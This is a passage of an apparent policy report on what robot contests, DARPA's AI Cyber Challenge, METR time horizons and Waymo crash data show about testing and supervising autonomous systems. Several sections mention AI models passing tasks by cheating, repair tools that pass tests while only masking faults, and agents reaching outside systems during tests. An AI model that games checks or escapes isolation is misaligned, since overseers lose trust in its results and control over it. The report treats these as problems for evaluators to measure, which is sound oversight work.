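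The judges who operated the robots were a selected group. They had technical knowledge, and those prone to sickness in virtual reality could not be operators. For the final, XPRIZE picked the judges with the most experience from the semi-final. Completion times improved on the second day, partly because the judges were getting better. XPRIZE also assigned each team two operators so that average skill was about the same across teams. This makes a ranking fairer but hides the difference between a good operator and a weak one, which an authority would want to see. Even without this balancing, two runs per team would be too few to separate the operator's effect from the machine's. One team scored five points less in its second run because its software or network failed.

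Teams measured an average network delay of 1 millisecond and a worst case of 100 milliseconds. Judges still saw systems whose video arrived several seconds late, and they named this as a frequent cause of failure. The extra delay arose elsewhere between the camera and the screen, so a rule that limits only network delay would have passed those systems.

After each run the judges answered 23 questions. How well they could handle objects correlated strongly with their score for their own experience (0.81, where 1 is a perfect match) and with the number of tasks completed (0.63). Perceived delay correlated only weakly with both (−0.36 and −0.22). Delay could still matter, because the teams all shared a fast network and the judges rated the two best systems as fast.

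Judges also noticed that a few teams hesitated to press the emergency stop when their robot was in danger. Pressing it ended the run, and some of these robots broke so badly that they couldn't compete again. The time limit on manual control in the Triage Challenge gives teams a similar reason to delay intervening. A contest about supervision should let a run continue after a stop, or at least not penalize a stop that the judges consider justified.

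### Measures for a supervision rule

An authority writing a rule for remote supervisors needs figures on communication delay, workload, the number of machines per person and the time a person takes to notice a fault. The contests recorded some of these much better than others.

| Measure | Robotics Challenge | Subterranean Challenge | Avatar XPRIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | DARPA set the bandwidth, and evaluators timed the tasks | Depended on the terrain and each team's relays | Teams measured the network, and judges rated the delay they felt |
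| Workload | Evaluators graded the operators' effort from 1 to 3 | MARBLE counted its supervisor's interventions | Judges rated how easy and tiring the system was |
| Machines per person | One robot, with nine people in one team | Eight robots and one supervisor in one team | One robot, one operator |
| Time to notice a fault | Evaluators counted incidents, with no staged faults | No staged faults | No staged faults |

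The organiser should measure delay over the whole chain, from an event in front of the camera to the robot's response to the command. If the picture reaches the town's office one second late and the stop command takes another second, a car at 30 km/h comes about 17 metres closer in that time. A supervisor who would otherwise have to notice the car at 50 metres must then notice it at 67. The organiser can add delay in steps, such as half a second, one, two and five seconds, and record the delay at which supervisors begin to accept gaps in traffic that are too short. In the last step, the organiser should cut the link without telling anyone.

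Workload is harder to observe, so the Robotics Challenge evaluators graded how much the operator had to specify. At level 1 the operator clicks on a destination and the robot works out the footsteps, at level 2 the operator gives directions, and at level 3 the operator places every footstep by hand. A judge can record the level by watching the screen. The level also relates to speed. Robots that crossed the rubble step by step, at level 3, took 7 minutes 40 seconds on average, while those that drove through the loose debris at levels 1 and 2 took 4 minutes 47 seconds. Part of that gap comes from the different robots and obstacles.

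The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can be left alone. If a delivery robot needs 15 seconds of attention every 5 minutes, one person could supervise at most 20 robots, and only if no two needed attention at once. In practice two will, or one will need constant attention, as the CERBERUS robot with the homing bug did. The maximum is useful mainly for rejecting a company's plan that exceeds it.

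*An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), by CoSTAR, which sent eight robots into the Subterranean final, describes a test in a limestone mine in which one operator deployed ten at once: four robot dogs, four wheeled robots and two drones. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) follows IHMC's progress since 2015, when its operators guided every task closely. Its newest robot goes through doors and sorts objects at several stations in tens of seconds, and the operator can largely neglect it. These developers' own accounts make it plausible that one person can direct several drones and ground robots. However, a mine has no passing cars, and an operator who can look away most of the time won't necessarily notice when the robots need help.

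The authority needs to measure how long a supervisor takes to notice a fault, as in the town's blurred-camera test. A frozen picture would be harder to notice, because a frozen view of a quiet street looks like a live one. The organiser can run the test with five, ten and twenty robots on the screen. The results should include the slowest times and the faults that nobody noticed, since an average over the faults that were noticed would leave out the ones most likely to end in a collision.

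## Testing software agents with no human help

In the last column of the town's table, nobody is available to help the robot. Robot contests rarely test that condition fully. The Urban Challenge banned remote control, but officials could still pause any car. Software contests can test the condition more fully, because an organiser can run the programs on isolated computers that nobody can access during the contest.

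DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested software agents that worked with no human help. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security faults in open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and utilities depend on such code, and volunteers maintain much of it. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, co-sponsored the challenge and contributed $20 million, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

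DARPA had tried the idea before in the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final was in August 2016. The *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) describe a head-to-head tournament between automated systems. At the time, security software recognised threats from patterns that human analysts had written, and DARPA wanted systems that could defend a program without that help. The teams worked on specially made programs, so a good result showed little about how a system would handle everyday software. For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA switched to real projects, limited the systems to finding and repairing faults, and gave the teams access to large language models.

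### Locking the teams out

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest's database and the finalists' code in *SoK*, the most detailed account of the final. Some of them work at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which was part of the winning team, and others at Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, so their account isn't independent.

Forty-two teams competed in the semi-final in August 2024. The best seven received $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA sent every system 53 challenges drawn from real projects, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

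Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers revoked each team's access to its own system when the round opened and restored it after the round closed. DARPA's server sent tasks and the team's system answered them, according to lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug. The systems could connect only to that server, AI models the organisers had approved, and whatever they needed to build and run the software under test. A team that tried to get round these limits risked disqualification.

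Officials in the Triage Challenge had to time how long people stood at the controls, which was unnecessary in the AI Cyber Challenge because nobody could reach the controls. The town could come close to the AI Cyber Challenge's conditions by locking the company out of its control room for a week of deliveries and posting town staff with stop buttons at the crossings.

People still helped a great deal before the round. Five of the seven teams collected test inputs from public databases in advance. DARPA also held three unscored rehearsals, the first of which had only two challenges, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). Zhang and colleagues credit the rehearsals with preventing failures in the final, since teams and organisers could fix what had gone wrong. The systems therefore ran without human help for 143 hours, but only after people had spent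 a year tuning them. A company that wants approval for an unattended system based on such a result should have to show that it prepares the system as thoroughly for each new customer.

### How DARPA checked an answer

Suppose a program that opens photographs crashes on one damaged file. A system that discovers the fault submits the file, and DARPA's server runs the program on it to check that it crashes. The system may then submit a change to the program's code that repairs the fault. The server applies the repair to the original code, rebuilds the program and tests that it still works, for example by opening ordinary photographs. After the deadline, the organisers try the repaired program on every file that they or any of the teams found to trigger the same fault. If any of those files still crashes the program, the repair doesn't count for that fault.

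So each team's discoveries tested the other teams' repairs. The town could do something similar by recording every near miss one company's robot has at the crossing and restaging it for all the other companies' robots.

A confirmed fault earned up to 2 points and a repair up to 6, because a repair saves the maintainers more work. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline, 12 hours for a whole program and 6 hours for a recent change to one. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a fault report supplied by DARPA was right, and a bonus for correctly matching repairs to faults. A system that submitted the damaged photograph and a working repair halfway to the deadline would earn 1.5 points for the fault, 4.5 for the repair and 3 for pairing them. If it paired the fault with the wrong repair, it would lose points.

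### What lost points

DARPA multiplied each team's score on a challenge by a factor for accuracy:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of correct submissions divided by the number of correct plus incorrect submissions. A system loses almost nothing if it is right 90% of the time, 6% if it is right half the time, and 13% if it is right 40% of the time.

Even this mild penalty decided second place. Before penalties, the system from the security company Theori was about 7 points ahead of the one from Trail of Bits, another security company. But only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits, so Theori lost 16.3 points and finished third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

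The penalty suits a contest meant to encourage teams to try new techniques. A regulator would be more interested in r itself, because if half of a system's submissions are wrong, the people checking them waste about half of their checking time.

DARPA also left one kind of error out of r. A repair that removed the fault but broke another function of the program earned no points, yet didn't count as incorrect. DARPA reasoned that programmers often submit a change, see a test fail and try again. That is sensible where tests catch the damage before anyone uses the program, but a regulator should count every broken function when a system installs its own repairs.

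The guide also lists tricks that lead to disqualification. One is hiding a fault with an unrealistic repair, such as fixing a fault in how a program releases memory by never letting it release any. Another is preparing a lookup table that matches known projects to known faults. The rules also barred teams from comparing the contest's code with their own copy of the same project, because the differences would have revealed the faults DARPA had planted. Any organiser who plants faults in public material needs a similar rule.

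### How the denominator changes the result

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted faults and repaired 43. At the award ceremony in August 2025, Carney reported these as 77% and 61% of 70 planted faults (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68% even though the numbers found and repaired stayed the same. The seven missing faults may have belonged to five challenges that DARPA didn't score, but its correction doesn't explain the change.

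Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) incorrectly reported that the teams had found all 70 planted faults, when they had found 54. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also contains an error. It states that the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", but they patched 43 of the 54, which is 80%.

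| Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 54 faults found by any system | 70 planted, first count | 77% |
| 54 faults found by any system | 63 planted, corrected count | 86% |
| 43 faults repaired by any system | 70 planted, first count | 61% |
| 43 faults repaired by any system | 63 planted, corrected count | 68% |
| 43 faults repaired by any system | 54 found | 80% |
| 28 faults found by the runner-up alone | 63 planted, corrected count | 44% at most |
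| 19 faults repaired by the runner-up alone | 63 planted, corrected count | 30% at most |

The last two rows use figures from Trail of Bits (2025). Their rates are upper limits because the company's totals may include faults that DARPA hadn't planted. For a regulator, these rates matter more than the choice between 63 and 70. DARPA's headline figure counts a fault as found if any of seven systems found it, but a hospital would probably install only one. A regulator who approved the runner-up's system based on the 86% would credit it with about twice the rate it achieved, even before allowing for the confidence bound on so few faults.

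A system can also improve its accuracy rate by answering only when it is sure. DARPA gave the systems 13 fault reports to judge, eight of them right and five wrong. The Trail of Bits system judged only one report and got it right. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 of the 13 correctly (77%), which is far more useful. Organisers should publish how many cases each system declined.

Comparing the final with the semi-final is just as risky. In the 2024 semi-final, the systems found 22 of 59 planted faults (37%) and repaired 15 (25%). DARPA also reported one real fault, in the database engine SQLite3. By the final, the AI models were newer, the budgets were larger, and DARPA no longer required a system to find a fault before it could score for repairing it. The organisers had also made many of the final's faults easy to find so that those challenges would test repair.

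The finalists also found 18 real faults that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for them. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real faults and 12 repairs, perhaps because they had more time to check the results. Nobody knows how many real faults the projects contain, so a success rate can't be calculated for them. A contest needs planted faults so that a regulator can calculate a success rate, and real faults to show that the skill carries over to everyday code.

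DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per competition task. According to Carney's slides, the unit is one success, meaning a confirmed fault, a repair, a correct judgement of a report or a correct pairing. The slides also list total spending of $359,000, which would cover about 2,360 successes at $152 each. The points on the scoreboard allow for about 700 at most, so the $152 figure probably counts duplicates or leaves out part of the cost. Dividing the whole $359,000 by the 54 faults that the systems repaired (43 planted and 11 real) gives about $6,600 per repair. That may still be a good price for a serious fault, but it is more than 40 times DARPA's figure.

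### What drove the scores

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the lead to Team Atlanta's system continuing to run. DARPA released the challenges in seven phases, and Team Atlanta's system scored until the end, while the Trail of Bits system stopped scoring after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. The Lacrosse system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same fault, ran out of computing resources and crashed. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug ranked second to Team Atlanta's at finding faults, but a bug in the part that submitted repairs left it with 14 points for repairs, compared with Team Atlanta's 171.

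With an engineer on duty, several of these failures might have lasted minutes instead of days. The scores measure how well a system works unsupervised, and they understate what it could do with a little help. An organiser could separate the two by running a second round in which one engineer may restart a system but not direct it, and by logging every restart. If the scores rise sharply, that would support requiring a person on call. A coding system that stops responding leaves the code as it was, which is a safe fallback, so the town would need to weigh the same failure much more heavily in a robot crossing a road.

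DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required a system to outperform the best publicly available tools to win a prize. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested some simple tools on its 63 planted faults. Fuzzing, a long-established method that tests software on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, found 34 of them on its own. The comparison favors fuzzing because the researchers gave it ideal conditions, with the right part of the program already selected. They still concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

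Together, the finalists' systems found 22 faults that fuzzing had missed. Finding many of these required understanding a file format or following a rule in the code, which random variation rarely achieves. The systems also missed faults that the simple tools could find, often for mundane reasons. One project has 4.9 million lines of code, and building it filled some systems' disks. Some faults appear only when a program runs several times, so systems that ran each test once threw away correct findings.

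Zhang and colleagues usually couldn't tell why a system had missed a particular fault. The teams had chosen which logs to upload, and DARPA had designed the logging for live monitoring and scoring. When nobody is watching, the log is the only record of what the system did. A regulator should therefore specify before the run what the log must contain, including intermediate results and the reasons for each decision, and should accept a result as valid only if the log is complete.

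### Repairs that passed every test and were still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simple AI repair tools the planted faults and the input that triggered each one. They checked the repairs automatically by rebuilding the program, repeating the crash test and running the functional tests. Two people then independently reviewed the repairs that passed.

| Tool | Faults with a repair that passed the automatic checks | Faults with a repair that people also accepted |
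|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a general coding assistant | 53 of 63 (84%) | 33 of 63 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval, a small specialised repair tool | 57 of 63 (90%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

Some rejected repairs treated only the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. Others changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests didn't cover. One repair to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

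The AI models cost $341 for both tools, and the human review took two person-weeks. Any plan that relies on a person to approve each repair has to allow time for review, because the tools can propose repairs far faster than people can check them.

The finalists' systems mostly did better than the two simple tools, but their results varied widely. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of Team Atlanta's repairs at 84%, Trail of Bits' at 79% and Theori's at 32%. The organisers audited results after the round, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the contest didn't judge whether repairs were correct in substance. Some of the 43 repairs in DARPA's headline may therefore be wrong.

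### Maintainers as reviewers

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that each team could earn up to $200,000, with a maximum of $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked their work with the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code. By the end of the programme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 faults in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000.

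In this arrangement a person has the final say, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. The teams had to adapt their systems to it. In the contest, a system only had to satisfy a scoring program, but maintainers need reports they can read. The systems also had to handle more varied material than DARPA's uniform challenges. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the systems. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of these companies, and that some couldn't get the necessary permissions.

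The follow-up shows that a system built to run without people can be useful when people review its work, but it provides little evidence about the review itself. The published figures don't include how many repairs the teams proposed, how many the maintainers rejected, or how long the maintainers spent on each one. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the maintainers caught incorrect repairs or accepted them because they passed the tests.

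An organiser could test whether maintainers catch bad repairs by mixing repairs known to be wrong into the proposals, with the maintainers' consent, and counting how many they accept. The maintainers should face a realistic number of proposals a day, because a reviewer who catches every error in five proposals may miss several in fifty. A regulator could use the result to judge whether requiring a person to approve each change is an effective safeguard.

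### General AI agents, time horizons and harnesses

The AI Cyber Challenge tested complete systems on one kind of job. General AI agents, which use a language model to do many kinds of computer task, are harder to score. One common measure is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt them, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

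A horizon of ten hours means that the agent fails half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, though the agent may need much less time. A regulator could easily misread it to mean that the agent can safely work alone for ten hours. When deciding what to permit, a regulator would want the horizon at a much higher success rate, which would be shorter.

The number also depends on how the evaluators treat cheating, where a model passes a task by breaking its rules. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such runs. In working time, that ranges from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. The lowest figure, which comes from the strictest count, is the right one for decisions about oversight, because a supervisor can see that a task has failed, but a task completed by cheating looks finished.

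An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its task and tools and manages its memory. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

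Both scores are valid, but a standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, while a harness close to the one in the product better shows what customers will get. A regulator should therefore test the model together with the harness that the company will ship, and require a new test if either changes. DARPA largely avoided this problem because each team had to enter a complete system. Finalists also had to publish their systems as open source, so a regulator in another country can rerun them.

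AI agents under test reached outside systems in 2026, so the rules of any such contest should require isolation. DARPA's short list of permitted connections is a good starting point. The organiser should also record all network traffic on separate computers, where the agents can't alter the record. The rules should state in advance that judges will count any run in which an agent gets out as a failure and publish it separately, as they would a collision. If judges discard such runs, the results will omit the most dangerous behaviour.

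## Working out how much a result proves

Even a complete count of runs that includes collisions and escapes doesn't establish the true failure rate. After ten clean crossings, the town's delivery robot could still have a failure rate as high as about 26%. The authority can calculate this upper limit itself for any number of runs.

### The bound after a clean record

Let p be the robot's true failure rate, the chance that any one crossing goes wrong. The chance that a crossing goes right is then 1 − p. If the crossings are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance that n crossings in a row go right is (1 − p)ⁿ.

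A robot that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of ten clean crossings, so a clean record gives little reason to doubt that the robot is that bad. At a failure rate of 20% the chance drops to 11%, and at 30% to under 3%. The 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the bound for ten clean crossings is 26%. There is a shortcut when p is small. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × p ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

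| Clean runs | Exact 95% bound | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound is a worst case, and a robot with ten clean crossings may well fail much less than 26% of the time. But halving the bound takes about twice as many runs, so a contest with a handful of runs per team can't support a strict limit.

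The same reasoning works when some runs fail. In the earlier example, the robot completed 19 of 20 crossings on a dry road by day, 18 at dusk and 11 on a wet road. The upper bound on its failure rate is 22% for the dry road and 28% for dusk. For the wet road, the town can instead calculate the lowest failure rate consistent with nine failures in 20 runs, which is about 26%. Twenty runs per setting are therefore enough to show that the robot does worse on the wet road than on the dry one, but far too few to show that it is safe on a dry road or that dusk makes any difference.

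All of these figures depend on the runs being independent, and contest runs rarely are. MIT's Talos treated a slowly moving car as a fixed obstacle because of one threshold in its software, and it would probably have done the same on every run with a slowly moving car. Thirty crossings at one kerb on one afternoon share the light, the road surface and the software version, so the town may learn little more from them than from three or four. It would learn more from thirty crossings spread over several sites, days and robots. It should start a new count after a software update.

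### Why the winner's record flatters

Suppose 20 teams enter a contest, each team's robot succeeds half the time, and each makes five runs. The chance that a given robot succeeds five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. In that case, the organiser announces a winner that is no better than the rest of the field.

The confidence bound is also too low here, because five clean runs give an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate, but this winner fails 50% of the time. If the authority had picked one robot before the contest, the bound would have been too low at most one time in 20, but because it picked the robot for its score, the bound is too low in almost half of such contests. With a single scored run per team, as in the Subterranean Challenge's final, some robot in this field would almost certainly have a perfect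 record.

An authority can correct for the size of the field by dividing the 5% by the number of teams before it calculates the bound. For 20 teams, this raises the bound from 45% to 70% after five clean runs, and from 9.5% to 18% after 30. It is usually better to use the contest only to choose the robot, then test that robot again and count only the new results. Thirty clean new runs give a bound of 9.5% without the correction, and a lucky winner that succeeds only half the time would repeat its five successes one time in 32.

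A company can make a system look better than it is by running ten trials in private and submitting only the best one, so the authority should make it register each trial in advance and hand over every result. Pooling results from several systems can also overstate what one system can do. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, counted a fault as found if any of seven systems had found it.

### From contest tasks to repeatable tests

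Contests rarely leave time for 30 runs of one task, so a regulator who wants a tight bound has to turn the task into a test that others can repeat. This has been done most fully for rescue robots, whose tests moved from the RoboCup rescue league to the standards body ASTM International. According to NIST, users, developers and test administrators have equal representation on ASTM's committee. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi counted fifteen standardised test methods, which emergency services had used to choose robots and had begun using to train operators.

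Each method tests one requirement on its own. ASTM International's *ASTM E2827-11* covers only crossing ramps that tilt the robot in different directions, and testers can scale the apparatus for robots of different sizes. *ASTM E2854/E2854M-21* (2021) tests how well a teleoperated robot can manoeuvre and inspect over a radio link with a clear line of sight. Because the tests are separate, a regulator can tell whether a robot that stops in rubble has lost traction or its radio link.

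The test rules also fix things that contests leave to the teams. NIST tells testers to keep the robot's configuration the same for the whole suite of tests, so nobody can fit large tracks for the stairs and small ones for the narrow passage. The operator works out of sight and earshot of the robot. Expert operators set the score that counts as 100% proficiency, and testers grade other people against it on the same robot. This comparison with experts is probably the most useful feature for a rule on human oversight, because the gap between an expert and a new employee shows how much the result depends on training.

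NIST's 10 to 30 repetitions are enough for a modest target, such as 80% reliability at 80% confidence. A robot that fails one time in five has a 17% chance of completing eight runs without a failure (0.8⁸), so eight clean runs show 80% reliability with 83% confidence. Seven clean runs give only 79%. If the authority allows one failure, it needs 14 runs, because the same robot has a 19.8% chance of failing at most once in 14. With 30 runs, it can allow three failures.

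The authority has to choose between these versions before testing begins. A robot that fails one time in five passes the eight-run test 17% of the time and the 14-run test 20% of the time. If the tester starts with eight runs and extends the test to 14 only after exactly one failure, that robot passes 26% of the time. The target is also loose, because eight clean runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the robot fails less than about 31% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing a rescue robot, which can try the stairs again, but hardly for a robot that crosses roads, where a failure can put it in front of a car.

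Winfield and Studley describe two kinds of benchmark in the RockIn competition, one for a robot's parts and one for its overall performance. Using both can reveal problems that neither would reveal alone. Suppose the delivery robot detects the car in 28 of 30 isolated tests and brakes in time in 29 of 30. If the two faults are unrelated, about 27 of 30 complete crossings should succeed. If only 20 do, the trouble probably lies in how the parts work together, for example because a detection reaches the brakes too late.

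The European METRICS competitions, led by France's national metrology (measurement science) laboratory, also address measurement error, or how far a reading may be from the true value. If two judges timing the same takeover can differ by half a second, they can't use a two-second limit to separate an operator who takes 1.8 seconds from one who takes 2.2. An organiser can measure this disagreement by having several judges score the same recorded run.

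| Format | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contest run | The course and the scoring on the day | The robot's set-up, the cause of a failure, and whether the result would recur |
| NIST and ASTM test method | One requirement, the apparatus, the robot's configuration and the number of runs | Whether the robot copes when several difficulties come together |
| RockIn functionality benchmark | One subsystem in a precise set-up | Whether the subsystems work together |
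| RockIn task benchmark | The complete job | Which subsystem caused a failure |
| Metrological evaluation, as in METRICS | The error in the measurement | Whether the task resembles daily service |

The rescue league combines contest runs with standard tests (RoboCup, 2021). Robots repeat each standard test to establish reliability, and they search a 400-square-metre maze for simulated victims.

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, followed three service robots from 2023 to 2025. Two cleaned a park and a pedestrian underpass, and the third helped visitors in a library. As the settings became more realistic, the robots met difficulties that uniform measures only partly captured. Safety tests were a particular problem because they mostly come from industry. The standard for driverless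 industrial trucks represents people by two cylinders, one standing and one lying down. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that such tests assume healthy working adults who have learned about the risks. If a delivery robot detects the standing cylinder 100 times out of 100, the upper bound on its miss rate for that cylinder is 3%, but the town still doesn't know how often it would miss a toddler.

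### Counting miles instead of runs

For road vehicles, regulators usually count failures per mile. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, treats each mile as one run. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

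The 275 million miles are enough only if no one dies. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and a test with an 80% chance of detecting that driverless cars have a death rate 20% lower than human drivers would take 11 billion. Far fewer miles are needed for more common events. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without a crash.

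No contest has covered anything close to these distances. If all 11 finalists in the Urban Challenge had completed their 60 miles without a fault, the combined 660 miles would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 220 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash in about 526,000 miles, according to the figures Kalra and Paddock used.

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to demonstrate safety this way before a company put its cars on sale. Waymo has since accumulated the miles in commercial service, driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data page, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which slightly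 lowers the required failure-free distance, to about 250 million miles.

Waymo has therefore driven far enough to pass the simplest version of the test, if nobody has died. It doesn't publish deaths separately, explaining that its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant comparison, but a regulator should ask for the number anyway. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, gives totals that work out to about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers on ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in none or one, that would already be significantly fewer, but three would not.

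A lack of deaths in a small fleet shows very little about its safety. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million or so driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about one time in three.

"Failure-free" also needs a definition. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports, from the police account, that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. His death counts if the regulator includes every death in a crash that involves a driverless car, but very likely doesn't if it includes only deaths that the driverless car caused. That decision can move the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million, so the regulator should make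 it before seeing the record.

### What the fleet studies add

For events less severe than a death, the evidence is now strong, at least for one company on ordinary streets.

| Source | Driverless miles | Measure | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer |
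| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

Waymo's figure for the worst crashes works out to about three, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 95% upper bound on a count of three is just under eight, which is still more than 85% below the human figure. Insurance data show a similar reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Waymo took part in that study too.

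The independent analysis by Teoh and colleagues therefore carries the most weight, although it relies on mileage that Waymo published. The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report real collisions. The three researchers read the reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 incidents involving self-driving cars from all companies, they judged only 22% possibly reportable. These judgments are subjective, but the police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and only 16% of those they didn't.

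The evidence for individual cities and crash types is much weaker than the overall result. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles. This is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6 to 11 crashes per million miles, and the human rate was 3.5. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. An authority that wants to know whether the cars are safe in its town or around bicycles may have almost no evidence, even if the company has driven 50 million miles elsewhere. More driving can settle such questions. By June 2026, with 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 3.25 for human drivers.

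Many of the driverless cars had nobody on board, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no better. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the more serious crashes of driverless and human-driven cars from 2021 to 2024. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its crashes set off an airbag 82% less often, which doesn't depend on passengers. That answers much of the objection for crash rates. A regulator should still ask for results with and without passengers, since the empty trips may be on different roads and at different times.

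Companies, like contest teams, are subject to a selection effect. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, note that only one company has published enough data for a rigorous comparison. The sample that Teoh and colleagues examined had 64 possibly reportable driverless crashes involving Waymo and 41 involving Cruise, a rival that stopped its driverless service in October 2023. They could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because they had no usable mileage for it. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its miles, so the published results probably make the industry look safer than it is. Jang's method needs no mileage and covers every company, but it can show only which kinds of crash are unusually common or rare, not how often the cars crash.

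Teoh and colleagues stress that a fleet isn't safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nearly all comparisons with human drivers also cover only ordinary streets. Waymo has limited freeway mileage and leaves freeways out of its published crash comparison.

### What a few runs can settle

The distances above apply to claims that failures are rare. A single success can settle whether a task is possible. When five vehicles finished DARPA's desert course in 2005, they showed that a machine could drive 132 miles off-road by itself. Similarly, RAND's testimony on driverless cars explained that a road test could show that a car has basic driving skills but couldn't assess its safety performance. For the town, one clean crossing in the rain is a reason to continue testing in the rain, provided that the judges recorded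 whether anybody was steering.

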